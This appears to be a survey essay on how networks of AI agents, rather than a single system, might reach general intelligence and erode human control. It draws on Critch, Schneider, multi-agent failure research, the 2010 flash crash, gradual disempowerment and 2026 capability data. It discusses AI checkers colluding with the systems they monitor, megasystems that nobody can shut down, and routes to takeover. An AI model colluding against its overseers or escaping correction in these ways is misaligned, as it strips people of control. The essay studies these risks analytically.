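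Aligning each AI with its owner might not help. Suppose ten companies have perfectly obedient AI managers, and each board still reviews its manager's decisions. A company that drops the reviews earns 5 extra units of profit, but the economy becomes harder to control, which costs each of the ten companies 1 unit. The company gains 5 − 1 = 4 units whatever the others do. But if all ten drop their reviews, each loses 5 units (5 − 10 = −5). Every board would rather that all ten kept the reviews, but an AI that faithfully pursues its own company's profit will recommend dropping them. People who own no company also suffer, and none of the ten AIs represents them.

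Some researchers objected that the AIs in Critch's story are misaligned in the ordinary sense. An AI that really served its shareholders could expand as fast as its rivals and still spend the proceeds on what shareholders want, including breathable air. Supporting humanity would take only a tiny share of a vastly larger economy. Well-aligned AIs might also be better than people at negotiating an agreement to keep the reviews.

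Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees, and that boards under pressure would tell their AIs to stop consulting them. Small departures from what people want could then add up. If each decision has a 99.99% chance of matching the board's wishes, the chance that 10,000 independent decisions all match is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and for a million decisions it is practically zero. But most mismatches would be trivial, and people could correct many of the others, so the calculation doesn't show that they would add up to a catastrophe.

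The critics are right about the story as written. Its companies pursue opaque goals left over from early training, so alignment has already partly failed, and competition is not the only cause of the catastrophe. The ten-company example removes that complication, but its boards could solve their problem with an enforceable agreement. So Critch's case depends on companies and countries failing to agree on limits while they still can. That failure isn't inevitable, but it is quite possible, since in the model of racing teams, the more hostile the teams are to each other, the more they have to lose by being cautious.

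A transition with many powers could still be fast. In Critch's fastest story, automated organisations trading in a new digital currency have made deals with almost every major company by day 150. Early in the second year, they begin to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. Critch thinks this would be more likely with several competing powers than with one, because competition favours whoever produces fastest. He accepts that a single power could also do this, and he does not estimate either probability.

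He also imagines a "flash war" between two countries whose automated systems watch for an attack and respond with total retaliation. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. Giving officers the final decision does not prevent the war, because they believe the false alarm and have orders to retaliate. More reliable detectors or a less drastic policy of deterrence would reduce the danger.

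### Schneider's Global Brain Argument

The philosopher Susan Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, is more concerned with what may emerge when AI services connect to one another and to their users. Her Global Brain Argument has four premises:

1. AI keeps improving until at least one system is "hyperintelligent".
2. At least one hyperintelligent system is a global brain, with an integrated presence across the Internet that includes or works with leading apps and search engines.
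3. People become nodes in this system, sending information to it and receiving information back.
4. If the first three premises are true, these people are part of a global brain.

The conclusion that connected people become part of a global brain follows from the premises. The first premise is easier to satisfy than it sounds, because Schneider uses "hyperintelligent" for both superintelligences and "savant systems", which are far better than people at some things and have serious weaknesses at others. The language models of 2024 could write a ten-page paper in seconds, but they also invented facts and tended to agree with their users. Schneider is therefore justified in saying that hyperintelligence already exists, though we can't infer from this when superintelligence will arrive.

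The third premise does not require brain implants. Someone who scrolls through TikTok supplies data, an algorithm uses it to choose the next video, and that video affects what the person watches and thinks. Schneider calls anyone in such a loop a dynamical node, unlike a beach camera that only sends out pictures. These loops exist, but people can't be nodes in a global brain unless there is one, so the third premise depends on the second. Schneider accepts the third while leaving the second open, which her evidence doesn't justify.

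The second premise is the hardest to establish. Schneider's global brain must draw on much of the Internet's content and have abilities such as memory, attention and prediction. Like an economy, it must also be a complex adaptive system, meaning that its parts learn and interact without a complete central plan and its overall behaviour can surprise people who know the rules for each part. She gives Google's services as an example of a possible beginning. Search, email and maps share data and AI models, and by her figure Google handles about 92% of searches. Companies have an incentive to connect such services further, since customers like a phone that can unlock their car and tell them where they parked it.

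Schneider says she cannot tell whether the second premise is already true, since a global brain might have hidden abilities. If present trends continue, she expects it to become true within five to ten years of January 2025, when she finished the paper. She suggests that measures of complexity could show how closely services are integrated, but doesn't apply any.

Schneider also distinguishes two kinds of global brain. An organisation controls a "leashed in" global brain, while an autonomous one forms its own goals and acts on them, possibly in ways its owners cannot predict or understand. A system could combine the two, with an organisation in charge overall and some parts acting independently. Heylighen's definition excludes the leashed kind, which belongs to the single-system route. An organisation's control over a global brain would not protect the public from that organisation, and Schneider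 warns that a government could use a leashed system for near-total surveillance.

### Megasystems without an owner

An AI megasystem is a large system formed by interconnected AI services, possibly from several companies. Schneider's megasystem control problem is that nobody may be able to correct the whole system. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a volatile personality called Sydney in February 2023, Microsoft could restrain it because it owned the chatbot. No company has that power over a system made of its rivals' products, and no government has it over services based all over the world. One company's safety measures might also interfere with another's. Schneider compares testing chatbots one at a time to studying a single bird in order to explain a flock.

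Her main example of unplanned behaviour between AIs is a simulated game of hide-and-seek at OpenAI, in which teams of agents learned to hoard objects to gain an advantage. The agents were learning to win a game, so it is not very surprising that they found unexpected tactics. The example does not show that commercial services will combine into a larger system with goals of its own.

Schneider's network identification problem is the more practical difficulty of working out what belongs to a network. One app can send data to several networks that use it for different purposes, so the networks overlap and even experts may not know where each one ends. Governments may also run secret "shadow megasystems" that draw on public ones. If people don't know which servers, companies and agencies belong to a system, they can't be sure they have shut it down. That uncertainty threatens human control even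 if the system has no goals.

The same problem makes Schneider's theory hard to test. If a hidden global brain would look much like ordinary Internet traffic, failing to find one is only weak evidence against it. Nor is the difficulty of searching evidence that one exists. She has good evidence that people and AI services affect one another in loops that no single authority oversees. It is still conjecture that these loops will form one system, that the system will acquire its own goals, or that those goals will endanger people.

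### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

A network can do harm without being a mind. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) divide failures among AI agents into three classes by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but act in incompatible ways. Hammond and colleagues trained one driving model on the American convention of moving right for an ambulance and another on an Indian convention of moving left. Both models had the goal of letting the ambulance through, and each convention works well when everyone follows it. But the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

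Conflict occurs when agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any other. This definition includes wars, lawsuits and overfishing. It also covers an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. If everyone's assistant did this, many reserved tables would sit empty. Critch's companies are in conflict in this sense, even though they trade peacefully.

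Collusion is cooperation that people don't want. German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017, and profit margins rose by 28% in local markets with two competitors. Such algorithms can learn to collude without being programmed to, because collusion is profitable. Collusion could also undermine many plans for a safe network. Drexler's services and Turchin's net of AIs both rely on some systems to check others, and a checker that colluded with the systems it checked would give people false confidence.

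Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as agents get better at communicating and predicting one another. But conflict and collusion may get worse, because an agent more skilled at pursuing its goals can also be better at winning a harmful contest or fixing prices. Aligning each agent with its user does not solve this if the users have opposing interests.

However, Hammond and colleagues deliberately concentrate on risks and say little about the benefits of many agents, which may include greater robustness and less concentrated power. Their classes therefore help in planning tests but cannot show that a network would be more dangerous than a single system. Governments have also begun to study the subject. Australia's industry department funded *Risks and controls for multi agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026).

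### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped cause a collapse in US share prices that mostly reversed within about half an hour. The collapse began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors were already nervous about Greece's finances. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the Dow Jones index had fallen 161 points, about 1.5%, by 2 p.m.

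Most of the timeline below comes from the regulators' findings, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote in *The Flash Crash*. The figures for the final half-second and the reopening come from Duffy (2010), who testified to the US Senate for CME, which runs the exchange. All times are Eastern.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. |
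| 2:32–2:45 | The program sold about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion, while prices fell rapidly. |
| 2:45:28 | The E-mini fell 12.75 points in about half a second. Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remained, under 1% of the amount that morning. The exchange's software stopped trading. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumed after five seconds, at 1,056.75 points. The price reached 1,097 within three minutes. |
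| 2:40–3:00 | In more than 300 shares and funds, over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini was almost back to its level before the crash, and most other prices had recovered. |

MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reported that the Dow was down nearly 1,000 points at its worst, but it finished the day down 348. The crisis lasted 36 minutes, and the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) took almost five months to explain it. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates their full findings to 30 September.

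The fund's program was set to sell contracts at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price. This was dangerous because volume can rise even when nobody wants to keep what they buy. If one trader buys a contract from the program and quickly resells it to another, the resale adds to the volume, which makes the program sell faster.

A simple model shows how this could make trading volume keep growing. Let *B* be the number of contracts that other people trade each minute for their own reasons, and let *m* be the total number of trades that result from each contract the program sells, including resales. If volume was *V* in the last minute, it will be *B* + 0.09*mV* in the next. With *m* = 5, volume settles at about 1.8 times *B*, and with *m* = 10, at ten times *B*. If *m* is above about 11, volume grows every minute for as long as the program has contracts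 to sell. This threshold is like the one in Fermi's reactor. The real market was more complicated, but the model shows how a rule that looks sensible can become dangerous when other traders respond to it.

Kirilenko and colleagues compared the crash with the three previous days and found that the fastest traders, who hold contracts only briefly, responded to price changes in the same way throughout, so they were not malfunctioning. The market had relied on them and similar middlemen to absorb sales, but together they never held more than about 6,000 contracts, while the fund wanted to sell 75,000. A test of one of their programs on an ordinary day would have shown the same behaviour and given little reason to worry.

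The recovery began when the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, under a rule set in advance, because a chain of automatic orders threatened to move the E-mini more than 6 points. During the pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders but not trade, and an auction then set the new opening price. The fall had taken half a second, too fast for any human supervisor to react. People still mattered to the recovery, because longer-term investors eventually stepped in and pushed prices up, according to slides on *The Flash Crash*, an earlier version of the research.

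The exchange could stop the E-mini because all trading in it took place on one platform. It could not stop trading in other markets, where some shares kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. The SEC and the exchanges therefore designed pauses for individual stocks. Similar disruptions still followed in October 2014, when US government bonds had a sudden "flash rally", according to the LSE, and in August 2015, when the prices of many funds diverged from the value of their holdings, according to Encyclopedia.pub.

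The crash shows that automated systems can interact badly with almost no warning, and that a fast, simple safeguard can work before anyone understands the cause. But the market had advantages that a global brain might lack. Its operator could switch off the part where the trouble began, outside investors could judge for themselves what shares were worth, and the exchanges could cancel some of the most absurd trades afterwards. A network that released a dangerous virus or started a war could do damage that pausing it would not undo.

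### Losing influence slowly

The exchange halted trading because the price was about to leave a fixed range, but a society gradually handing its work and decisions to machines would have no such limit to trigger a halt. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this process could permanently end human control, even if AI never makes a sudden leap and no machine tries to seize power.

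Kulveit and colleagues first ask why governments, markets and cultures serve people as well as they do. Partly, people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These institutions also depend on people. A company needs workers and customers, a government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and an idea needs people to pass it on. Kulveit and colleagues think the influence people get from being needed is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

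In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI did nearly all the work, most people would lose their wages and much of their power as customers. Companies could still grow by selling to one another, as they do in Critch's story. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment if people stay rich but make a shrinking share of economic decisions. In absolute disempowerment, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and other necessities. Even relative disempowerment would be a permanent loss of human control if people could not reverse it.

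Governments might also come to need their citizens less. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil, which can be less responsive to the public because they depend less on taxing it. A state that taxed AI companies might be similar, and it could also replace its police and soldiers with machines that never refuse an order. Culture could lose a safeguard too. In the past, an ideology that destroyed its believers tended to disappear with them, but one that spread among AIs would not depend on human survival.

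Kulveit and colleagues argue that harm can spread between institutions as easily as protection can, so we can't rely on governments to protect people from a harmful economy, or on voters to restrain a harmful government. If the state supports everyone out of taxes on AI profits, for instance, people gain an income but become dependent on a state that no longer depends on them. Meanwhile, AI companies can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. All this could happen even if every AI carried out its task exactly as instructed. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop this process, and think it could end in human extinction.

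This weakens the case for a gradual transition, such as the smooth move to a global brain that Heylighen expected. A slow change gives people more time to notice mistakes, but that time is useful only while they still have the power to act, and in this scenario they lose some of that power every year. Suppose workers' share of income starts at 60% and shrinks by a twentieth of its current level each year. No single year would look like an emergency, since the largest drop, in the first year, is only three percentage points, but the share would halve in about 14 years and fall to 10% in about 35.

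Early signs might even be encouraging. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise at first while AI takes over more and more tasks, then collapse shortly before AI can do them all. Voters who waited for wages to fall before demanding action would have missed the years when they had the most influence.

A slow decline could also end suddenly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a build-up of smaller disruptions that weakens society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. For example, a country that had run its power grid with AI for thirty years might have no engineers left who could run the grid by hand when the AI failed.

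*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes Kulveit and colleagues, and a similar account by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. This is a serious gap, because AI needs chip factories, electricity, investors and political support. Mass unemployment could lead to a government that restricts AI, or to a financial crisis that cuts off its funding. An interruption might give people a chance to regain control, but it could also be a disaster in itself. The objection is weaker if AI businesses can grow mainly by trading with one another and people stay prosperous enough not to rebel.

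People might also keep their influence by owning the machines. Kulveit and colleagues accept that shares or government payments could replace wages, but ownership has value only while the state enforces it. Norway offers some hope, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a large income that doesn't come from ordinary taxpayers. But the Norwegian state still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries, courts and army. We have no example of a democracy that stayed accountable to its citizens after machines had taken over those jobs too.

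## Will general intelligence come from groups of AI agents? The claims of 2025–2026

Critch, Schneider and Kulveit all describe networks of machines that become powerful enough to endanger people, but they leave open whether a network would reach general intelligence before a single system does. In December 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind argued that a network might do so first. Early in 2026, three members of another Google team went further and rejected the idea of a lone superintelligent machine. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so some of both groups' assumptions can now be checked.

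### The patchwork hypothesis

*Distributional AGI Safety*, by Nenad Tomašev and four colleagues, proposes that AGI may first appear as a patchwork, a group of agents that is generally intelligent although no single member is. The hypothesis is based on how uneven AI abilities are. A model that reasons at doctoral level about a hard problem may make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. If different agents have different gaps, and each passes the tasks it does badly to agents that do them better, the group will have fewer gaps than any of its members.

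The paper's example is a financial analysis of a company that none of its four agents could have produced alone. Agent A divides up the job. It asks agent B, which can search the web, for market news and the company's official filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, works out the trends from those figures and the news. Agent A then combines everything into a summary.

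The example is modest because B, C and D differ mainly in their tools. A developer who gave one agent a search engine, a document reader and a place to run code would not need the other three. The patchwork has a lasting advantage only where specialists remain better or cheaper than a general model with the same tools.

Tomašev and colleagues argue mostly from price. Suppose the best general model charges $10 for a task, while a specialist charges $1 but fails one time in ten. A firm that tries the specialist first, and calls the general model only after a failure, pays $1 + 0.1 × $10 = $2 on average. If the general model's price falls to $1.50, the same approach costs $1.15, still a small saving. But if finding the specialist, handing over the task and checking the result cost another 50 cents, the total is $1.65, and it is cheaper to use the general model every time.

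Shared communication protocols reduce that last cost. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (2024) gives AI systems a standard way to connect to data and tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol (2025) lets agents from different developers exchange tasks. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of such standards may do as much to produce general intelligence as improvements in the agents themselves. The network will stay sparse if connecting agents stays expensive, but if it becomes almost free, the network could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards for it. A slow start would not be very reassuring, because companies that adopted electricity and computers spent heavily on reorganising their work before productivity rose, and agents may follow the same curve.

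### How it could arrive unnoticed

A laboratory can test a single AGI before releasing it, but a patchwork of agents has no release date, and tests of individual agents would miss abilities that only the group has. Nobody could test every combination, because a marketplace of 10,000 agents has about 50 million possible pairs and more than 400 trillion possible groups of four. Every agent might pass its own safety test while some combination of them could do something dangerous.

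The group's abilities might grow slowly as new agents joined. Those abilities might also jump in a day, even if no single agent improved, if somebody introduced a better orchestrator, a program that divides and assigns work as agent A does. Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork could even form without an orchestrator, if agents could find one another and buy the skills they lacked.

They suggest looking for groups that routinely solve tasks none of their members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects to count as general. Another sign would be a cluster of agents that keeps exchanging a lot of information and starts to work as a permanent core. Both signs are sensible, but the agents would belong to many rival companies, and an observer would need records from all of them. The observer would also face Schneider's problem of working out where a network ends.

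*Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) models mathematically how such groups form. Agents that share a codebase or a queue of tasks get in one another's way when they all do the same thing, so each can gain by taking a different role. In the model, crude agents can sustain a pair of roles, such as programmer and reviewer, but not a whole organisation. If real agents behave this way, today's simple teams are weak evidence about what more capable agents will form. However, the model is a theory of how roles could arise and does not establish that a general intelligence will result.

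A group that includes people can still count as a patchwork AGI. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that this could make the idea trivial, since a large company with good software can already do nearly everything people can do. They therefore count such a group as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives and coordinate the work, and give humans only narrow expert tasks or manual ones. For example, agents might choose a disease, design a drug and pay a technician to run one test on it. If a laboratory director chose the disease and could reject the drug, the agents would only be helping with a human project.

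The technician is part of the network but controls almost nothing, and may not even know what the test is for. The distinction matters for safety because Heylighen's hope that people would be safe inside a global brain requires at least some of them to have the director's job.

### Why a group might outperform its best member

Two other papers from 2026 argue for groups on more general grounds. *Position* (2026), which disputes that enlarging one model is the only path to AGI, appeals to the No Free Lunch theorem. The theorem states that no method does better than any other when averaged over every possible problem. *Position* accepts that real problems are not a random sample of possible ones, and argues that agents with different strengths fit the structure of real problems better than one model does. However, a network with an orchestrator is also a method, so the theorem applies to it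 as much as to a single model. The case for networks therefore depends on the structure of real problems, which a large enough model might also learn.

Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) draw on the history of peptic ulcer research in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*. For decades, doctors disagreed about whether stomach acid or bacteria caused ulcers. An influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria, and research on them almost stopped. A few dissenters continued, and by 1984 they had strong evidence that bacteria were responsible. If everyone had read the early evidence the same way, as a thousand copies of one model might well do, the right answer might have been lost.

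Singer and Garzino Demo also rely on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, which gives conditions under which a varied group of problem-solvers beats a group of the best individuals. For example, suppose eight possible designs are in a row, with scores of 10, 8, 20, 15, 5, 30, 12 and 40. One agent always tries the design two places further on, another tries the design three places further on, and each moves only if the score improves. Starting from the first design, the two-place agent gets to 20 and stops, because the next design it tries scores 5. A second copy of it would stop there too. The three-place agent stops at 15. Working together, the two different agents get from 20 to 30 with a three-place move and from 30 to 40 with a two-place move.

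But one agent that could make both moves would also reach 40. The theorem excludes such agents because it covers only problems so hard that no individual always finds the best answer. That reasonably describes human science, but it may not describe a superintelligence working on the problems that would give it power. People who fear a single system fear it because it might have all the useful moves.

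Today's groups of agents also have less variety than the theory requires. Genewein and colleagues observe that the agents' specialisation is often superficial, because they are the same general model with different instructions. Such groups often gain much more from doing many things at once, as a firm does when it hires more people for the same job, than from having different skills. It is an open question how far a group of near-identical models can outperform its members working separately. Singer and Garzino Demo accept that current multi-agent systems fall short of the varied teams they have in mind.

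### Were earlier leaps in intelligence social?

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, say that the idea of one titanic mind making itself godlike is "almost certainly wrong". In their account, every earlier explosion of intelligence came from a new kind of group rather than from better individual brains. Among primates, intelligence rose with the size of the social group rather than the difficulty of the habitat. Language then let each generation build on what the last had learned. Writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions keep knowledge and carry out plans for longer than any person could. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their role in the whole economy, so the system was in a sense more intelligent than the scribe.

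According to the essay, language models extend this sequence because they learn from the record of human communication. Evans and colleagues find something like a debate between points of view inside single reasoning models. They expect the next explosion to involve eight billion people and hundreds of billions of AI agents, later trillions, in changing combinations. One person might direct many agents, or one agent might serve many people. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy a part and combine the results. Evans and colleagues expect intelligence to grow "like a city", and they warn that planning for a "monolithic singularity" will produce policies against a technology that may never exist.

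The history is plausible, though it probably understates the role of individual brains. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to talk. Better brains and better groups seem more likely to have developed together.

Even if the history is right, a single system could still dominate. Past leaps were social partly because nobody could redesign a brain. Genetic change takes thousands of years, and culture was a faster way to improve. Genewein and colleagues point out that AI systems lack this limit because they can get quick and detailed access to their own code and design. They conclude that design changes could matter far more for AI than they have for humans since *Homo sapiens* appeared. This removes much of the reason to expect the old pattern to continue.

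Social intelligence has also been a very effective means of domination. Language and cooperation allowed humans to take over most of the planet, and it made no difference to the other apes that their rivals were a society rather than a single mind. Writing and bureaucracy helped states conquer peoples who had neither. If the next leap in intelligence is social in the same sense, humans could be in the apes' position.

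The essay's own evidence about reasoning models creates another difficulty. If a debate inside one model counts as social, then a single company's system can be thoroughly social while it answers to one owner and has one set of goals. Evans and colleagues may be right that a powerful intelligence will have many interacting parts, but this doesn't settle who controls them. A more limited conclusion still holds. A company that listened only to copies of its own model might miss ideas that others would find, so it would have some reason to keep trading and talking with the rest of the world. Outsiders would have some bargaining power as long as the company had that reason.

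The network scientist Petter Holme criticised the essay in a friendly blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026). He argues that groups produce collective stupidity as well as collective intelligence, and mentions falling returns on investment in science as a sign that collective intelligence doesn't scale very well. He suggests, without claiming to know, that humanity got this far because its collective intelligence exceeded its collective stupidity, and that the two may now cancel out, in which case neither people nor their agents would get much further. He advises against reasoning from human society at all, because the pursuit of profit could soon make groups of AI agents quite unlike it.

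The advice is sound, and it applies to hopeful and gloomy comparisons alike. Holme's suggestion that progress might hit a wall has held up less well, since AI progress sped up in the months after he wrote. He also worries about promises from people with a vested interest in them. The essay's three authors all belong to a Google research team, and Google would have an interest in the view that policies against a single dominant AI are misdirected. That is no reason to reject the essay's argument, but governments should not relax their rules because of that argument.

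### Is superintelligence already here?

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, said in a November 2025 talk that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the form of corporations, democracies, religions and cultures (Harvard Gazette, *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*). All of these can do things that no person can do alone. Weyl regards AI as another way of extending human relationships. He thinks systems become dangerous when engineers separate them from people, because the systems then lose the feedback that would keep them stable.

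Under so broad a definition, networks reached superintelligence before anyone built a computer, but no corporation or church comes near the standard that Genewein and colleagues set for superintelligence. Weyl's examples also don't show that collective minds are safe. Corporations have poisoned rivers and religious groups have fought wars, even though both consisted entirely of people and received plenty of human feedback.

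Weyl's account of how groups think is more useful than his definition. After the Second World War, Japanese car makers gave workers carefully chosen information about the whole production process, which they used to improve their own step. No line worker can learn everything about making a car, so somebody has to guess which facts matter most. Weyl also stresses common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows a fact, knows that the others know it, and so on. In "The Emperor's New Clothes", everyone can see that the emperor is naked, but nobody acts on it until a child laughs in public.

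Human control of AI depends on common knowledge of this kind. If ten million people each privately suspected that a network had become dangerous, they might all keep using it because everyone else seemed content. Weyl thinks censorship in China and divisive social media in the West both weaken common knowledge. If so, they are undermining one of the things that would make the present global brain safe.

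### Single systems have caught up with part of the argument

When Tomašev and colleagues set out their hypothesis, they could point to the limits of individual agents, since most models had a time horizon of less than three hours on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes about half the time. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It reported that the best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

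Going from three hours to 27 takes a little over three doublings, though the exact lengths are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those human times could change a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so 27 hours could be as little as about 12 or as much as about 62. The doubling time, which is more important for judging the trend, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

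Ramez Naam thinks such figures mislead for a different reason. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), he compares extrapolated horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, the extrapolations are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Real research is messier than a test, with unclear goals and no automatic way to check an answer. METR's update included some tasks like this. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

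Long tasks are therefore much less of a limit than they were, but the models' judgement is still weak. This is a problem for the patchwork hypothesis, because passing tasks around helps only if some member of the group has the missing skill. If every leading model is poor at choosing what to research, a thousand of them may be poor at it too, and the group will have to get its judgement from people. Such a mixed group is less likely to escape human control, because the humans in it set the direction. But that protection would last only until somebody built a model with good judgement, which would close the gap for both single systems and groups.

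### Signs that ability is spreading

No developer's public models are far ahead of the rest. If one developer were far ahead, the distributed route would look hopeless. In Epoch AI's figures for November 2026, the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI were almost level. In October, Willison (2026) reported scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, with 58 points, scored higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 55. Other leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google tied at 53. Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes Kimi, promised to let anyone download the model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro also cost half as much to use as Opus 5.5.

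Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how far an open-weight model trails closed ones by counting the days since a public closed model first reached the same score. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and 93 days by 3 December. It grows by a day each day until another open-weight model scores higher. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

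| Open model | Days behind the best closed models at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

The gap has fluctuated since 2024, with no clear trend toward closing. How large a lead it represents depends on the pace of progress, as in the Foom debate. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, a 93-day gap puts the leader ahead by a factor of about 1.8. If it doubles every month, the factor is about eight. A steady three-month gap could therefore mean a network of near-equals now and one dominant system later, if progress speeds up.

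Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. If the leading company keeps a model to itself for three months before release, its real lead over open models is six months, and at the present doubling time the factor rises from 1.8 to about 3.2. The public comparison is a better guide to what customers can buy than to who could dominate, because a company seeking dominance would have good reason to keep its best model private.

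### Signs that it is concentrating

The best evidence about private models comes from a METR team that spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining whether AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the team's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. Its estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other laboratories.

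METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the team had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic may well have been right to do this, for safety as well as for profit. But Heylighen expected that any advance that helped one machine would also help the whole network, and here a company deliberately prevented that. Tomašev and colleagues feared that general intelligence could arrive unnoticed because it was scattered among many owners, but it could also do so inside a single company that does not publish its evidence.

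A doubled pace is not yet an intelligence explosion. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) describes a loop in which more capable AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to the total research effort, and the effort produces more capable AI. As in Heylighen's dispute with Chalmers, the question is whether the gains grow or shrink from one round to the next. Davidson thinks AI has provided much more labour than he expected. He is less sure how much this labour adds to the total effort, because researchers must also run experiments, and a shortage of computing power could hold them back. The recent speed-up rules out the view that this shortage would stop AI from making a big difference, but the shortage might still become severe later.

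Smaller competitors are at a disadvantage whether or not computing power limits research. If it does, whoever owns the most computers has the advantage. If not, the company with the best private model can use it to get further ahead.

If current trends in computing continue, almost everyone will be able to afford what today's best models can do, but hardly anyone will be able to afford to train the best model of the day. By the figures in *From AGI to ASI*, the largest training runs use about four times as much computing each year, while each dollar buys only about 1.5 times as much. The cost of a leading run therefore rises by a factor of about 2.7 a year, which would make it more than a hundred times as expensive after five years. Running a task of fixed difficulty, however, gets at least four times cheaper every year, so a job that needs a billion dollars' worth of computing now would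 cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years.

Cheap older models would be enough to run a hospital or a tax office, but they might not be enough to restrain the most powerful AI in a network. Genewein and colleagues note that in contests such as computer security, both sides have a reason to use the strongest models and as much computing power as they can. To restrain its most powerful member, a network of AIs would need other members that are nearly as powerful.

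People and ideas spread more easily than computers do. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported in August 2026 that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was leaving with several top researchers to found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate machine learning research. Dean would take his knowledge with him, but the new company would still depend on Google for some of its money and computing power. Axios also reported that humans at the leading laboratories were still choosing research goals, checking results and overseeing the computers. By the standard that Tomašev and colleagues apply to mixed groups, AI research in mid-2026 was still a human project with a great deal of machine help.

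This evidence fits a race among a handful of companies a few months apart. Each is pursuing a single system, and their rivalry keeps ability from concentrating in one place. Singer and Garzino Demo complain that laboratories, benchmarks and investors all focus on the next single model, which suggests that companies have not put their main effort into building networks of independent agents. The global brain in Heylighen's sense exists as the environment in which these companies compete, but there is little sign that it is more intelligent than they are.

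### A company full of copies

A company with one good model can run many copies of it. Genewein and colleagues describe groups of AGI agents, in the extreme case all copies of one model, that exchange information far faster than people can. Human organisations need layers of managers because a chief executive can talk to only a few people. An AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, so a single AI could steer a very large group without losing track of it.

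*AGIs as collectives* contrasts such a group with Drexler's separate services. The group's members might start out identical, and each would be generally intelligent, able to change roles and possibly to pursue large aims of its own. The group would therefore lack one of the main protections in Drexler's scheme, the narrow scope of each service. It would also differ from a patchwork AGI, because every member would already be an AGI.

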